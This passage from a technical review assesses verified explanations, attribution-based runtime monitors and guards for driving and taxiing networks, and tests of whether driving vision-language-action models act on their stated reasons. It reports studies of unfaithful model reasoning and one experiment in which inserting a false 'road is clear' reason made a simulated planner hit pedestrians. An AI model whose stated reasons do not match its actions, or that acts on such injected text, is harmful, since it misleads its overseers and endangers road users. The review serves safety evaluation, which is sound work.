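On small networks, this was up to 16 times as fast as VeriX+'s group search with the same verifier. For a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, the average time fell from 477 to 30 seconds. Most of the gain came from the new counterexample search.

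The largest network tested had about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters. Under the ordinary definition, an explanation took about four hours for digits and seven hours for CIFAR-10, and contained no counterfactual pixels. With the new definition and FaVeX, an explanation took an average of 74 minutes for digits and 109 minutes for CIFAR-10. The digit explanations contained 457 of 784 pixels, 207 of them counterfactual, and the CIFAR-10 explanations contained 733 of 1,024, 467 of them counterfactual.

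These averages come from only three images per dataset. The network's developers had also trained it to be easy to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably take longer. An engineer can't learn much about what the network used from a set that covers more than half of the picture.

### ViTaX and a single dangerous mistake

Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 kph speed limit is much more dangerous for a car than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. VeriX treats the two errors alike because it counts any change of class as a counterexample. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) introduced ViTaX, which analyses one alternative class that the user names.

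ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly the score of the dangerous class responds to them. It then searches for the largest number of top-ranked pixels that can all change by up to ε while the correct class is certain to score higher than the dangerous one. In an example with 16 features, the check fails for the top 16 and the top 8, succeeds for 4, fails for 6 and succeeds for 5, so the result is the top five features. Each check halves the range of possible answers, so a digit image with 784 pixels needs about ten checks.

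VeriX proves that the prediction holds if the pixels it highlights stay fixed and the others change. ViTaX instead lets the highlighted pixels change, keeps the others fixed, and proves that the prediction cannot become the dangerous class.

The obstacle detector shows how easily the two can be confused. At (0.81, 0.80), with ε = 0.4 and "no obstacle" as the dangerous alternative, both methods highlight the first pixel. VeriX's highlight correctly indicates that the detection is safe if the first pixel keeps its value. ViTaX's correctly indicates that the detection is safe even if the first pixel changes, provided the second does not.

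| | VeriX | ViTaX |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels that may change | All except the highlighted ones | Only the highlighted ones |
| Outcome the proof excludes | Any other class | The named class |
| Meaning of an empty set | No permitted change alters the prediction | The verifier cannot clear even the top-ranked pixel |

ViTaX's certificate therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will keep classifying the sign as "stop". The same change could switch the classification to "no passing" without contradicting the proof. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not extend to other classes, but elsewhere they say it shows that the original classification persists.

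In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ViTaX took 47 seconds per traffic sign and highlighted 31 pixels on average, while VeriX took 1,536 seconds and highlighted 765. The two sizes measure different things, although they count ViTaX's smaller sets as an advantage. A larger ViTaX set gives a stronger guarantee, since more pixels can change together without producing the dangerous class. A smaller set may mean that the network is fragile or that the verifier is weak. On a small digit network, an exact solver certified 130 pixels and a faster approximate one certified 111, so counting smaller sets as better would favor the weaker solver.

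A separate test confirms that the pixels ViTaX highlights are not a sufficient set. Wang and colleagues kept those pixels in each traffic sign image and replaced the rest with parts of images from the dangerous class. The network then predicted the dangerous class in 30% of trials.

ViTaX was also applied to TaxiNet, but the only reported results are example pictures. The highlighted pixels lay on the white lines near the centre for small changes in the output and further ahead for larger changes.

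### Exact rules for a control policy

Verification methods can also produce rules instead of sets of pixels. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) derives rules for control policies, which are networks that choose an action such as steering left or right. The method uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs that produce the same on-off pattern of neurons.

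To explain why the network chose an action, the method lists the inequalities that define the current region and those that make the chosen action score highest. It then removes any inequality that follows from the others. To explain why the network did not choose another action, it first checks whether that action could score highest anywhere in the same region. If not, it switches ReLUs on or off, first one at a time and then in larger groups, until it finds a region where the action can score highest. The explanation is the set of inequalities that differ between the two regions.

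For the obstacle detector at (0.81, 0.80), the first kind of explanation is "x₁ > x₂ and x₁ > 0.5". This rule describes the region exactly, but a detection does not require x₁ > x₂. At (0.80, 0.81) the rule changes to "x₂ > x₁ and x₂ > 0.5", although the output is the same. An explanation can therefore be exact and still as unstable as the gradient map.

The method suits networks with few inputs. If a learned controller replaced TaxiNet's one-line steering law, its rules would involve only the position and heading estimates. For a network that reads the taxiing image directly, each inequality could involve all 1,458 pixels. In the worst case, the search for an alternative action also requires checking every on-off pattern. Woods and colleagues present the method without experiments, and it does not yet cover convolutional networks.

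### How large a network these methods can handle

The number of ReLUs in a network usually predicts how hard it is to verify better than the number of parameters does, but Wang and colleagues report only parameter counts for their largest networks.

| Method | Largest networks | Time per image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, complete checks | 20 to 60 ReLUs | 2 minutes to 2.5 hours for taxiing images | A sufficient set without spare pixels |
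| VeriX, incomplete checks | 106,416 ReLUs | 2.4 hours | A sufficient set, perhaps with spare pixels |
| FaVeX | About 230,000 ReLUs | 1.2 to 1.8 hours | A sufficient set with some pixels unresolved |
| ViTaX | 693,802 parameters | About 1 minute | A guarantee against one class |

For the largest networks tested with ViTaX, Wang and colleagues used CP-Star, a solver from Hashemi and colleagues' 2025 paper *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*. The guarantee for those networks is therefore probably statistical, although Wang and colleagues describe ViTaX's guarantees as deterministic. The network behind the ViTaX figure also has about one twenty-fifth as many parameters as the largest one in the FaVeX experiments.

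Verifiers are improving quickly. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that verification is NP-hard in general but that recent tools handle much larger networks in practice. It names α,β-CROWN as the state of the art, and FaVeX already uses a version of that tool.

The number of pixels is a separate obstacle. The full-size TaxiNet network takes images of 72,000 pixels. VeriX averaged 2.6 seconds per check on its small convolutional taxiing network. At that rate, checking every pixel in one full-size frame once would take 52 hours. Treating whole objects as single inputs would reduce the number of checks, and a later section describes such sufficient sets. The FaVeX experiments also cover only feedforward ReLU networks, and De Palma and colleagues expect that other designs, which would include transformers, will first need better verifiers.

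## What happens when an explanation triggers a control action?

A runtime monitor built on an explanation reduces the explanation to a number and, if that number exceeds a threshold, triggers a fallback such as braking or handing control to a person. The verified explanations in the last section take too long to compute in a moving vehicle, so existing monitors use attribution maps or rules about the network's internal activity, neither of which comes with a proof.

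### Turning a map into a number

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built an early monitor of this kind for DAVE-2, an Nvidia network that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle. For each frame, ThirdEye averages 20 noisy gradient maps with SmoothGrad and then computes one of three scores. The first is the map's average brightness:

HA = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ

where hᵢ is one of the map's n values. The second is the average change since the previous frame:

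HD = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ,ₜ − hᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

The third score is the error a second network makes when it compresses and rebuilds a map. The network was trained on maps from normal driving, so it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly.

As written, HD is the difference between two averages, so it would be zero if the highlight moved from the lane markings to the sky without getting brighter or dimmer overall. The team fits the scores with a distribution that allows only positive values, so the software may use absolute differences instead. That version would register the move, but also every jump of an unstable map.

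Stocco and colleagues expect maps to become dimmer and more scattered before a failure, but their monitor raises an alarm when the first score, average brightness, is above the threshold. These alarms still preceded most failures in their tests, so the score carries some information, though perhaps not for the reason they give.

Many newer driving systems plan a path several seconds ahead and use more than one camera. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, adapted attribution to such planners, which take images from six cameras. They divide the images into small regions of similar colour and score any set S of regions by how far the planned path moves when the planner sees only S, and when it sees everything except S:

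F(S) = −λ₁ ‖P(only S) − P(x)‖ + λ₂ ‖P(all but S) − P(x)‖

Here P(x) is the path planned from the full images, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first term is best when S is enough to reproduce the path, and the second is large when removing S changes the path. The algorithm repeatedly adds to S the region that raises F most, and that increase is the region's attribution. To save time, it first ranks groups of neighbouring regions and then the regions within each group.

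The combination handles redundant evidence well. The obstacle detector from earlier outputs the larger of two pixel values. At (0.81, 0.80), with both weights set to 1 and hidden pixels set to black, F is −0.81 for the empty set. Adding the first pixel raises it to 0.01, and then adding the second raises it to 0.81. The two pixels therefore receive 0.82 and 0.80, whereas the gradient is zero for the second pixel.

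Yang and colleagues then reduce each map to three statistics:

- Entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is a pixel's share of all the attribution across the six images. It is low when a few pixels hold most of the attribution.
- Spatial variance, the average squared distance of the attribution from its centre within each image.
- The Gini coefficient across cameras, which is 0 if all six receive equal attribution and 5/6 if one camera receives everything.

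They reason that a planner is at risk when it relies on a small area or a single camera, because dirt or an obstruction there could change the path. But none of the three statistics depends on what the highlighted area contains. A map concentrated on a pedestrian gets the same values as one concentrated on a billboard of the same size in the same place. The planner may be right to concentrate on a pedestrian who is the only one in view.

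### How well the numbers predict failures

The ThirdEye monitor takes the highest score in each one-second window. Stocco and colleagues used laps in sunny weather to set a threshold that about 5% of normal windows should exceed. They tested the monitor on 349 failures in a driving simulator. About two thirds came from networks with deliberately introduced training faults, and the rest from rain, snow, fog or darkness. The only fallback was a warning to the driving system or a human driver, and the tests did not include braking or handover.

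The second and third scores gave warnings before 99% and 96% of the failures, with a precision of 44%, so more than half of the alarms were false. SelfOracle, an older monitor that checks whether the camera image itself looks unusual, gave warnings before 86% of the failures, with a precision of 31%. Stocco and colleagues also report a 49% advantage on a score that combines precision and recall (the share of failures preceded by a warning). However, SelfOracle's combined score is much lower than its average precision and recall would normally give, so the separate figures are a safer comparison.

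ThirdEye's success rate hardly fell when the warning had to come three seconds before the failure instead of one. This is weak evidence that it predicts failures, because an alarm that never stopped would catch every failure at any lead time. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the faulty networks were uncertain throughout the drive, in which case the monitor may have detected a bad network rather than an approaching failure.

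The precision would also be much lower in ordinary driving. Suppose one failure happens per hour and the monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of one-second windows. It would then give 180 false alarms for each correct one, a precision of about half a percent.

Yang and colleagues tested three planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. They fitted a simple model to the three statistics to predict whether the planned path would overlap another object's recorded position. Its AUROC was 0.77 for each planner, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.76 to 0.78 on scenes the model had not seen. The rank correlation with the planned path's distance from the human driver's path was about 0.30, so the statistics account for roughly 9% of the variation in rank.

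Yang and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold or trigger a fallback in these experiments, but their results show how well a threshold would work. When they flagged the riskiest tenth of frames in unseen scenes, they caught 40% to 42% of the frames whose path error was in the worst tenth. This is about four times the rate of random flagging, but they missed most of the bad frames, and most of their flags were wrong.

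The nuScenes figures come from recorded drives, in which the car follows the human driver's path regardless of the planner's output. They therefore cannot show whether a warning would arrive in time or whether braking in response would help.

The team also checked whether the statistics merely reflected busy scenes. Models based on the number and arrangement of visible objects reached an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.64. For the UniAD planner, however, the car's speed alone had a rank correlation of 0.40 with path error, compared with 0.30 for the attribution statistics. Ten scene variables and the statistics together reached 0.48, so the maps added information that speed did not provide.

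Replacing the attribution method with RISE, which uses random masks, lowered the AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.73. RISE also did worse on the deletion and insertion tests. These results are consistent with more faithful maps giving better warnings, but the evidence is weak because only two methods were compared.

Computing the map for one frame took between 174 seconds for GenAD and 1,270 seconds for UniAD. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 3.5 kilometres in 174 seconds. For now, the method is suited to selecting recorded scenes for an engineer to inspect.

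### What the system does after an alarm

Păsăreanu and colleagues' run-time guard for TaxiNet has an explicit fallback. The guard consists of rules about individual neurons in the network's last layers. The team recorded the neurons' values for 5,554 images and used decision trees to find combinations that occurred only when an estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule, with eight conditions, matched 755 images, and the error exceeded at least one of these limits on all of them. These rules were originally used to explain the network's correct and incorrect behaviour, although a person can learn little from a condition such as "neuron 85 is below −0.998".

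If an image matches a rule, the system discards the estimate and reads the camera again. After ten failures in a row, it aborts or enters a safe state. The rules add almost no computing time because the network already calculates the neuron values.

The guard rejected 17.9% of a separate set of 11,108 images. On the images it accepted, the average position error fell from 1.185 to 1.07 metres and the average heading error from 7.86 to 6.39 degrees. Both averages are still above the limits that define misbehaviour, so the guard accepts some bad estimates.

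To estimate what this does for the aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities. When the aircraft points straight ahead, for example, the unguarded network recognises this with probability 0.675. A simple controller then chooses to go straight, turn left or turn right, and the aircraft moves to a neighbouring position or heading class. Starting on the centreline, their published tables imply the following probabilities over a horizon of 30 steps:

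| Event | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Turns more than 35 degrees | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Aborts after ten rejected images | – | About 1 in a million |

The guard removes about a third of the taxiway departures and almost half of the excessive turns, apparently without adding aborted runs. The estimate for aborted runs comes from raising 0.179 to the tenth power, which gives about 3 in 100 million at each step.

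The multiplication is valid only if each reading is independent of the last. At 30 frames per second, ten readings take a third of a second, during which an aircraft flying at 5 metres per second moves less than 2 metres. A shadow that caused the first rejection would probably still be in view. In the extreme case where one rejection always leads to nine more, the chance of aborting at each step is 17.9% instead of 3 in 100 million.

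The probabilities of leaving the taxiway have the same weakness. The model draws a new estimation error at every step, but a persistent shadow can push the estimate in the same direction for many frames and cause the lasting displacement described earlier. The drop from 0.21 to 0.14 is therefore good evidence that rejecting suspicious images helps in the model, but it doesn't reliably show how often a real aircraft would leave the taxiway.

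Aborting also has risks. An aircraft that stops on a taxiway may block others, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may be in more danger than one that continues. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest slowing down or alerting an operator as alternatives.

### How a small image change can reach the brakes

A threshold turns a small change in the map into an all-or-nothing change in the vehicle's behaviour. How small that change can be depends on the stability of the map and of the alarm statistic. Let a(x) be the map for image x, and let s be the statistic, with an alarm whenever s exceeds a threshold. Suppose the map never changes by more than L_E times the change in the image, the Lipschitz constant described earlier, and the statistic never changes by more than L_a times the change in the map. Then

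|s(a(x′)) − s(a(x))| ≤ L_a ‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ ≤ L_a L_E ‖x′ − x‖

If the statistic is a distance m from the threshold, the alarm cannot flip as long as

‖x′ − x‖ < m / (L_a L_E)

With m = 0.1, L_a = 0.5 and L_E = 40, the limit is 0.1 / 20 = 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the usual 255 steps, each step is about 0.004. The guarantee therefore covers a one-step change in one colour value of one pixel, but not the same change in two colour values.

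A larger change doesn't necessarily flip the alarm. The bound is for the rare worst case, in which the map changes as fast as it can in the direction that most affects the statistic. Suppose the obstacle detector uses a SmoothGrad map with σ = 0.1, and an alarm sounds when the first pixel's credit exceeds 0.6. At (0.81, 0.80) that credit is 0.528, L_E is about 5.6 and L_a is 1. The formula guarantees that no change below 0.013 flips the alarm, while the smallest change that flips it is about 0.018. For the plain gradient map, L_E is infinite, so the formula gives no guarantee.

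Engineers also need an upper bound on L_E, because a search gives only a lower bound, which overstates the safe distance. If the search result is 40 but the true constant is 80, the alarm in the first example could flip after a change of just over 0.0025.

The choice of statistic matters as much as the choice of map. For an average over n map values, L_a is 1/√n. ThirdEye's average brightness, computed for a colour image of 140 by 320 pixels, has an L_a of about 0.003, so it changes very little when scattered parts of the map change, but it also cannot detect a highlight that moves without changing in brightness. Entropy has no finite L_a, because the slope of −p log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. A monitor that uses entropy therefore needs a different argument or a minimum value for p.

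Two thresholds can stop an alarm from flickering. If the alarm starts above 0.6 and stops only below 0.5, the statistic has to fall by at least 0.1 before the alarm switches off. With the constants in the first example, that requires an image change of at least 0.005.

A planner can also respond gradually. Suppose it lowers its target speed by 10 metres per second for each unit of the statistic. An image change of 0.005 then alters the statistic by at most 0.1 and the target speed by at most 1 metre per second. The same calculation would be difficult for planners that take written reasons as input, because changing a single word can alter the plan. The next section covers these planners.

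None of these calculations shows that the alarm is right, because if a stable map omits the cause of an error, the monitor will consistently fail to raise the alarm. Successive camera frames also differ by far more than the distance the guarantee covers, so engineers still have to measure how often the alarm flips during a drive.

### False alarms and delay

A camera running at 10 frames per second records 600 frames a minute, so if 1% of harmless frames raise an alarm, the driver or the brakes receive about six false alarms a minute. One remedy is to act only after three alarms in a row. If frames were independent, the chance of three consecutive false alarms would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and the system would act needlessly about once every 28 hours.

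A low sun or a dirty lens affects many frames in succession, so frames are not independent. Suppose that 1% of harmless frames still raise an alarm, but that each false alarm continues into the next frame with probability 0.9. The 600 frames then contain an average of 0.6 episodes instead of six isolated alarms. Since 81% of the episodes last at least three frames, the rule removes only about a fifth of them, and the system still acts needlessly about once every two minutes.

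Waiting for the third alarm also costs at least 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres. The delay is longer if the monitor sometimes misses the danger. If it detects a real hazard in 80% of frames, independently, the average wait for the first alarm is 1.25 frames. The average wait for three in a row is

(1 − 0.8³) / (0.8³ × 0.2) ≈ 4.8 frames

This adds about 0.35 seconds, or 7 metres, on average.

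A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If an obstacle is exactly 25 metres away, the car avoids it by braking immediately. If braking starts 0.2 seconds late, the car travels 4 metres before it begins to slow and hits the obstacle at 8 metres per second, or about 29 kilometres per hour.

Needless braking puts people in the cars behind at risk. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and a false alarm brakes the first to a stop. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car travels 30 metres before it starts braking and hits the first. Even when nobody is behind, drivers who get frequent false alarms learn to ignore the warning or switch it off.

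The right alarm threshold depends on the fallback action it triggers. A slight reduction in speed causes little disruption, so a weak alarm can trigger it. Emergency braking needs stronger evidence, preferably including data from a sensor that does not share the camera's weaknesses. A single AUROC is not enough to choose a threshold because it averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that would sound an alarm every few seconds.

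### Does the monitor need the explanation?

Vehicles already know their own speed and the path they plan to follow. A monitor based on an explanation is worth its extra computation only if it detects failures that these simpler signals miss. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, made this comparison for monitors that use a network's internal features. They examined LaneSegNet, which draws a map of the surrounding lanes, and VAD, which plans a path for the next three seconds. The table gives the AUROC for predicting several kinds of failure:

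| Failure | Internal features | Simpler signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet's lanes are off by more than 0.5 m on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD's path is more than 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD's path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| VAD's path passes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |

For LaneSegNet, the simpler signals describe only the lanes it has drawn, such as their length, curvature and confidence. For VAD they are 24 numbers: the vehicle's state, the driving command and the planned path. Adding the internal features to the simpler signals brought no statistically clear improvement for any of these failures. (The team did not report the combination for the last row.)

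The comparison in the second row is partly circular, because the simpler monitor is given the path from which the failure is calculated. The last two rows avoid this problem, because their failures depend on road boundaries and other road users, which the monitor was not given. The simpler signals still did as well or better.

A weaker comparison would have given the opposite answer. When Advani and colleagues predicted a mixture of path errors and collisions, the internal features scored 0.844. That was better than vehicle state and command (0.753) or path and command (0.815), but worse than vehicle state, path and command together (0.900).

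A monitor can also achieve a high AUROC by recognising a type of manoeuvre. For errors in the direction of travel, the driving command alone gave an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are much more common in turns than on straight roads. Within sharp turns, none of the monitors did much better than chance.

In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for internal features. Their monitor reads a planner's internal representations of road users, the road and the vehicle itself while the planner drives in the CARLA simulator, so the planner's mistakes affect what happens next. For the DriveTransformer planner, the monitor predicted failures within the next two seconds with an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a simple signal that measures how much recent plans and controls have changed. The monitor added less than 3% to the running time.

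Ranking frames well did not always lead to better alarms. When Liang and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance, the simple signal warned of 60.1% of DriveTransformer's failures, with false alarms on 4.3% of frames. The internal monitor warned of 43.7%, with false alarms on 5.2% of frames. For the other two planners, the internal monitor caught more failures than the simple signal. With thresholds chosen on the test routes, the average warning came only 0.7 to 1.2 seconds before the failure, counting missed failures as zero.

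The two studies do not contradict each other, because Liang and colleagues' simple signal contains much less information than the state, command and path that Advani and colleagues combined. Advani and colleagues used recorded drives, and their measure of lane errors excludes lanes that the network missed entirely.

Neither study tested attribution maps, which contain information about how the output depends on the image that a pooled summary of internal features may lack. But the audit does reveal a gap in the evidence for attribution. Yang and colleagues deliberately excluded measures of the planned path, such as its length and curvature, from their comparison because these are closely related to the errors they wanted to predict. That is reasonable for testing whether attribution merely reflects the scene, but a working monitor would already have the path, so an engineer needs to know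 what attribution adds to it.

There is some evidence that access to the network helps when the image looks normal. In the tests with faulty networks in sunny weather, ThirdEye's second score warned of all the failures, while SelfOracle, which uses only the image, missed about a quarter. However, Stocco and colleagues did not compare ThirdEye with a steering-angle monitor, which might also detect a badly trained network from its erratic steering.

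The better argument for explanations is that they can help someone decide how to respond to an alarm. AUROC measures only whether the alarm sounds on the right frames. If a faithful map points to one camera, the system could clean that lens or rely on another sensor, whereas with only a risk score, the obvious response is to brake. The map would have to be both faithful and fast to compute, which is rare among the methods described so far.

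Readable rules may be more practical. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, 2025) uses fuzzy rules, which allow a scene to belong to a category by degrees, to predict whether a perception model will make a mistake. The inputs are operating conditions rather than pixels. For example, one rule might classify the model as reliable in scenes resembling a city street in clear daytime weather with an image contrast of 0.67. The threshold is the boundary between predicted reliable and unreliable behaviour, and the response to an alarm is to stop relying on the model in those conditions.

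The same groups can serve as safety evidence. Suppose a group contains 400 test images and the model makes a mistake on 2% of them. The 95% sampling margin is

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 400) ≈ 0.014

so a cautious engineer would plan for an error rate of about 3.4%. Salvi and colleagues report that, on the dataset they used, their monitor improved safety more than existing monitors did while keeping the system available for its task. Availability matters because a monitor that rejected every image would prevent all perception errors and leave the car parked.

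These rules describe when the model fails, not which parts of an image it used. A rule might use rain to predict mistakes that reflections cause, and it would then not trigger on a dry road with reflective markings. An engineer can at least read a rule about rain and test it on a dry road, which is much harder with a rule about neuron 85.

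## Do the reasons a driving model states determine where it drives?

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), write a reason for each manoeuvre, such as "slow down for the red light", before they plan a path. A VLA takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and sometimes a navigation instruction. It outputs text and then a trajectory, a list of positions the car should reach over the next few seconds.

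*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the text can influence the trajectory. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with tokens that represent small movements. ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene and compresses the result into one internal vector, from which a planner generates the trajectory. Nvidia's Alpamayo models write a single sentence and store the internal features they computed for the images and the words. A second network uses these features to turn random noise into a trajectory in a few small steps. In all three designs, information from the images can also reach the trajectory without passing through the words.

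A reason such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk" implies that the trajectory depends on the reason, so a different reason would have led to a different path. It also implies that the reason matches what is in the image. Either claim can be true without the other. A car might brake because of the pedestrian in the image while the sentence has no effect, or it might brake because the sentence mentions a pedestrian who isn't there.

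### Editing the reason

To test the first claim, Manalu and colleagues kept the images fixed, edited the text each model had written and let the model plan again with the same random seed. They used five edits:

- deleting the text
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length
- swapping in a decision from another scene
- having a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left"
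- negating the decision with a fixed template

A planner may react to new wording even if the meaning stays the same, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

Here D is the average distance between corresponding points on two trajectories. They then compared Δ with the change in the trajectory when they blanked the cameras. The table gives Δ as a percentage of that change, for 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV.

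| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to missing or meaningless text than to any false decision. Some of that response may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost content, a problem that also affects removal tests for attribution maps. Alpamayo-1.5, the newer of the two Alpamayo models, responded consistently to the meaning of the text. Changing the decision in its text moved the path 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing it did, which is 19% of the 3.28-metre shift from blank camera images.

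Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reason had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it. Deletion alone would suggest that the text is irrelevant, just as blackening one pixel of the obstacle detector's input suggests that the pixel doesn't matter. Redundancy probably explains both results. The model generates its reason from the same images the planner uses, so the planner can usually manage without the text. A false reason, however, conflicts with the images, and the path then shifts some way towards one or the other.

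The 19% figure makes the influence look small partly because blanking the cameras removes the road, the traffic and the signals all at once, and few edits to one sentence should matter as much. The distances are easier to interpret. The rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. Reversing a half-metre nudge within the lane moves the endpoint only 1 metre, but braking gently, at 1 metre per second squared for 6.4 seconds, leaves a car about 20 metres short of where it would have been at a steady speed. The 2.1-metre average could therefore mean that the planner carried out most of the sideways edits and few of the braking ones, but there are other possible explanations.

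D also has no sign, so a path that changes in the wrong way counts as much as one that changes to match the edited reason. The share of scenes in which the path changed to match would better measure whether the trajectory follows the reason.

### The stated side and the driven side

Manalu and colleagues also looked at unedited outputs. For every scene in which the model's reason committed it to moving left or right, they checked whether the planned path ended on that side of the initial line of travel. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. The median endpoints of its "left" and "right" paths were 0.01 metres apart, compared with 7.06 metres for AutoVLA.

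This test is a poor fit for small manoeuvres because roads bend. After travelling a distance s along a bend of radius R, a car has moved sideways by about

s² / 2R

At 10 metres per second, a car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. Over that distance, even a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre shifts it about 2 metres sideways. If the road bends left and the car correctly moves half a metre to the right within its lane, its path still ends about 1.5 metres to the left, and the test counts this as a contradiction.

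Bends in the road explain the coin-toss result more easily than they explain the tiny gap between the medians. Left and right bends should roughly cancel over 155 scenes, so if the car carried out half-metre nudges, the medians should be about a metre apart. But if the endpoints vary by 5 metres from scene to scene, chance alone can shift the gap by about a metre. The figures therefore don't rule out that Alpamayo-1.5 usually makes the small movements it announces. A cleaner test would give the planner a "left" and a "right" reason for the same scene and subtract one path from the other to remove the effect of the bend.

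Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, accounted for bends in the road by comparing each path with the lane it best follows. They collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo-1.5 in simulated reconstructions of real drives and labelled them by hand. In 100 pairs the reason was sound, and in 74 of those the path carried out the stated manoeuvre. This 74% isn't directly comparable with Alpamayo-1.5's 46% in the side test, because the 74% includes easier decisions such as keeping to the lane or following another car. Information about the road's shape also improved their automatic checks. When they gave four language models the lane information as well as the raw path, the models' F₁ scores for detecting contradictions, which combine precision and recall, rose from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82.

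A runtime monitor could raise an alarm when the path contradicts the stated reason. Of the 26 paths that departed from a sound reason, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that followed one. Even a perfect detector of contradictions would therefore have raised 19 alarms about safe paths and missed 2 of the 9 unsafe ones. The monitor would also need another way to recognise unsound reasons, which the researchers had removed by hand.

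AutoVLA's high score may not mean that its text affects its path, because the model also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, the text and the path could both follow it without either affecting the other. The editing experiment also suggests that the text has little effect, since rewriting AutoVLA's decision moved its path only 8% to 10% as much as blanking the camera did.

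### Does the reason match the scene?

To test the second claim, Manalu and colleagues erased the object named in the model's reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera frame. They used an image editor that also removes shadows and reflections, and they discarded edits that left traces of the object. The model then generated a new reason and planned a new path. The edits covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

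None of the new reasons implied that the erased object was still present, but the new paths did not always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's reason changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of this mismatch but don't report how often it occurred.

It is fairly easy for a model to stop mentioning an object that has been erased from the image. Doing so shows that its text depends on the image, but a model that merely described the most prominent object in view would pass this test too. The test also erases only objects mentioned in the stated reason, so it can't reveal a cause that the reason omits. Finding one would require erasing unmentioned objects and checking whether the path changes.

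The reasons also often cite things that aren't there. Yu and colleagues judged 50 of their 150 reasons unsound, and 43 of those misdescribed the scene or made claims the images didn't support. One cited the need to keep distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Of the reasons for following another car, 40 of 52 were sound, compared with only 16 of 42 for changing lanes. The overall rate depends on the scenes, which the team chose for variety, and one person labelled most of them.

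### Why one test found no influence

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), published a month before the editing study, reached a very different conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5. In a scene where a car accelerates through a green light, the team replaced the model's reason with five others: be cautious, brake for a red light, accelerate, turn left and turn right. The five planned paths were almost identical, even when the team hid the cameras, the car's recent motion or both. The path also stayed the same when the team removed the reason but left the other inputs in place.

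This part of the study used a single scene, and the team judged the effect by eye from plotted curves. One scene can show that a reason sometimes has no influence, but not that it never does. The main text claims no more than this, but the appendix calls the reasoning in the driving models "functionally decorative". The editing experiment, by contrast, covered 349 scenes with three random seeds each and measured the differences numerically. An average shift of 0.64 metres is hard to see on a plot of a path tens of metres long.

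The choice of scene matters too, according to *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026). The team inserted false reasons into Alpamayo-1.5 while it drove in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, a false reason about a car ahead shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 0.39 metres, and a false reason to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The braking effect built up as the car drove, and after 5.9 seconds the car was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

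The team then put real obstacles in the simulated road and kept inserting the message that the road was clear. Without the message, the car stopped every time. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three of four. The message had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text has more influence when the visual evidence is weak. They warn that the simulator's images look unlike the real footage Alpamayo learned from, which probably exaggerates the effect.

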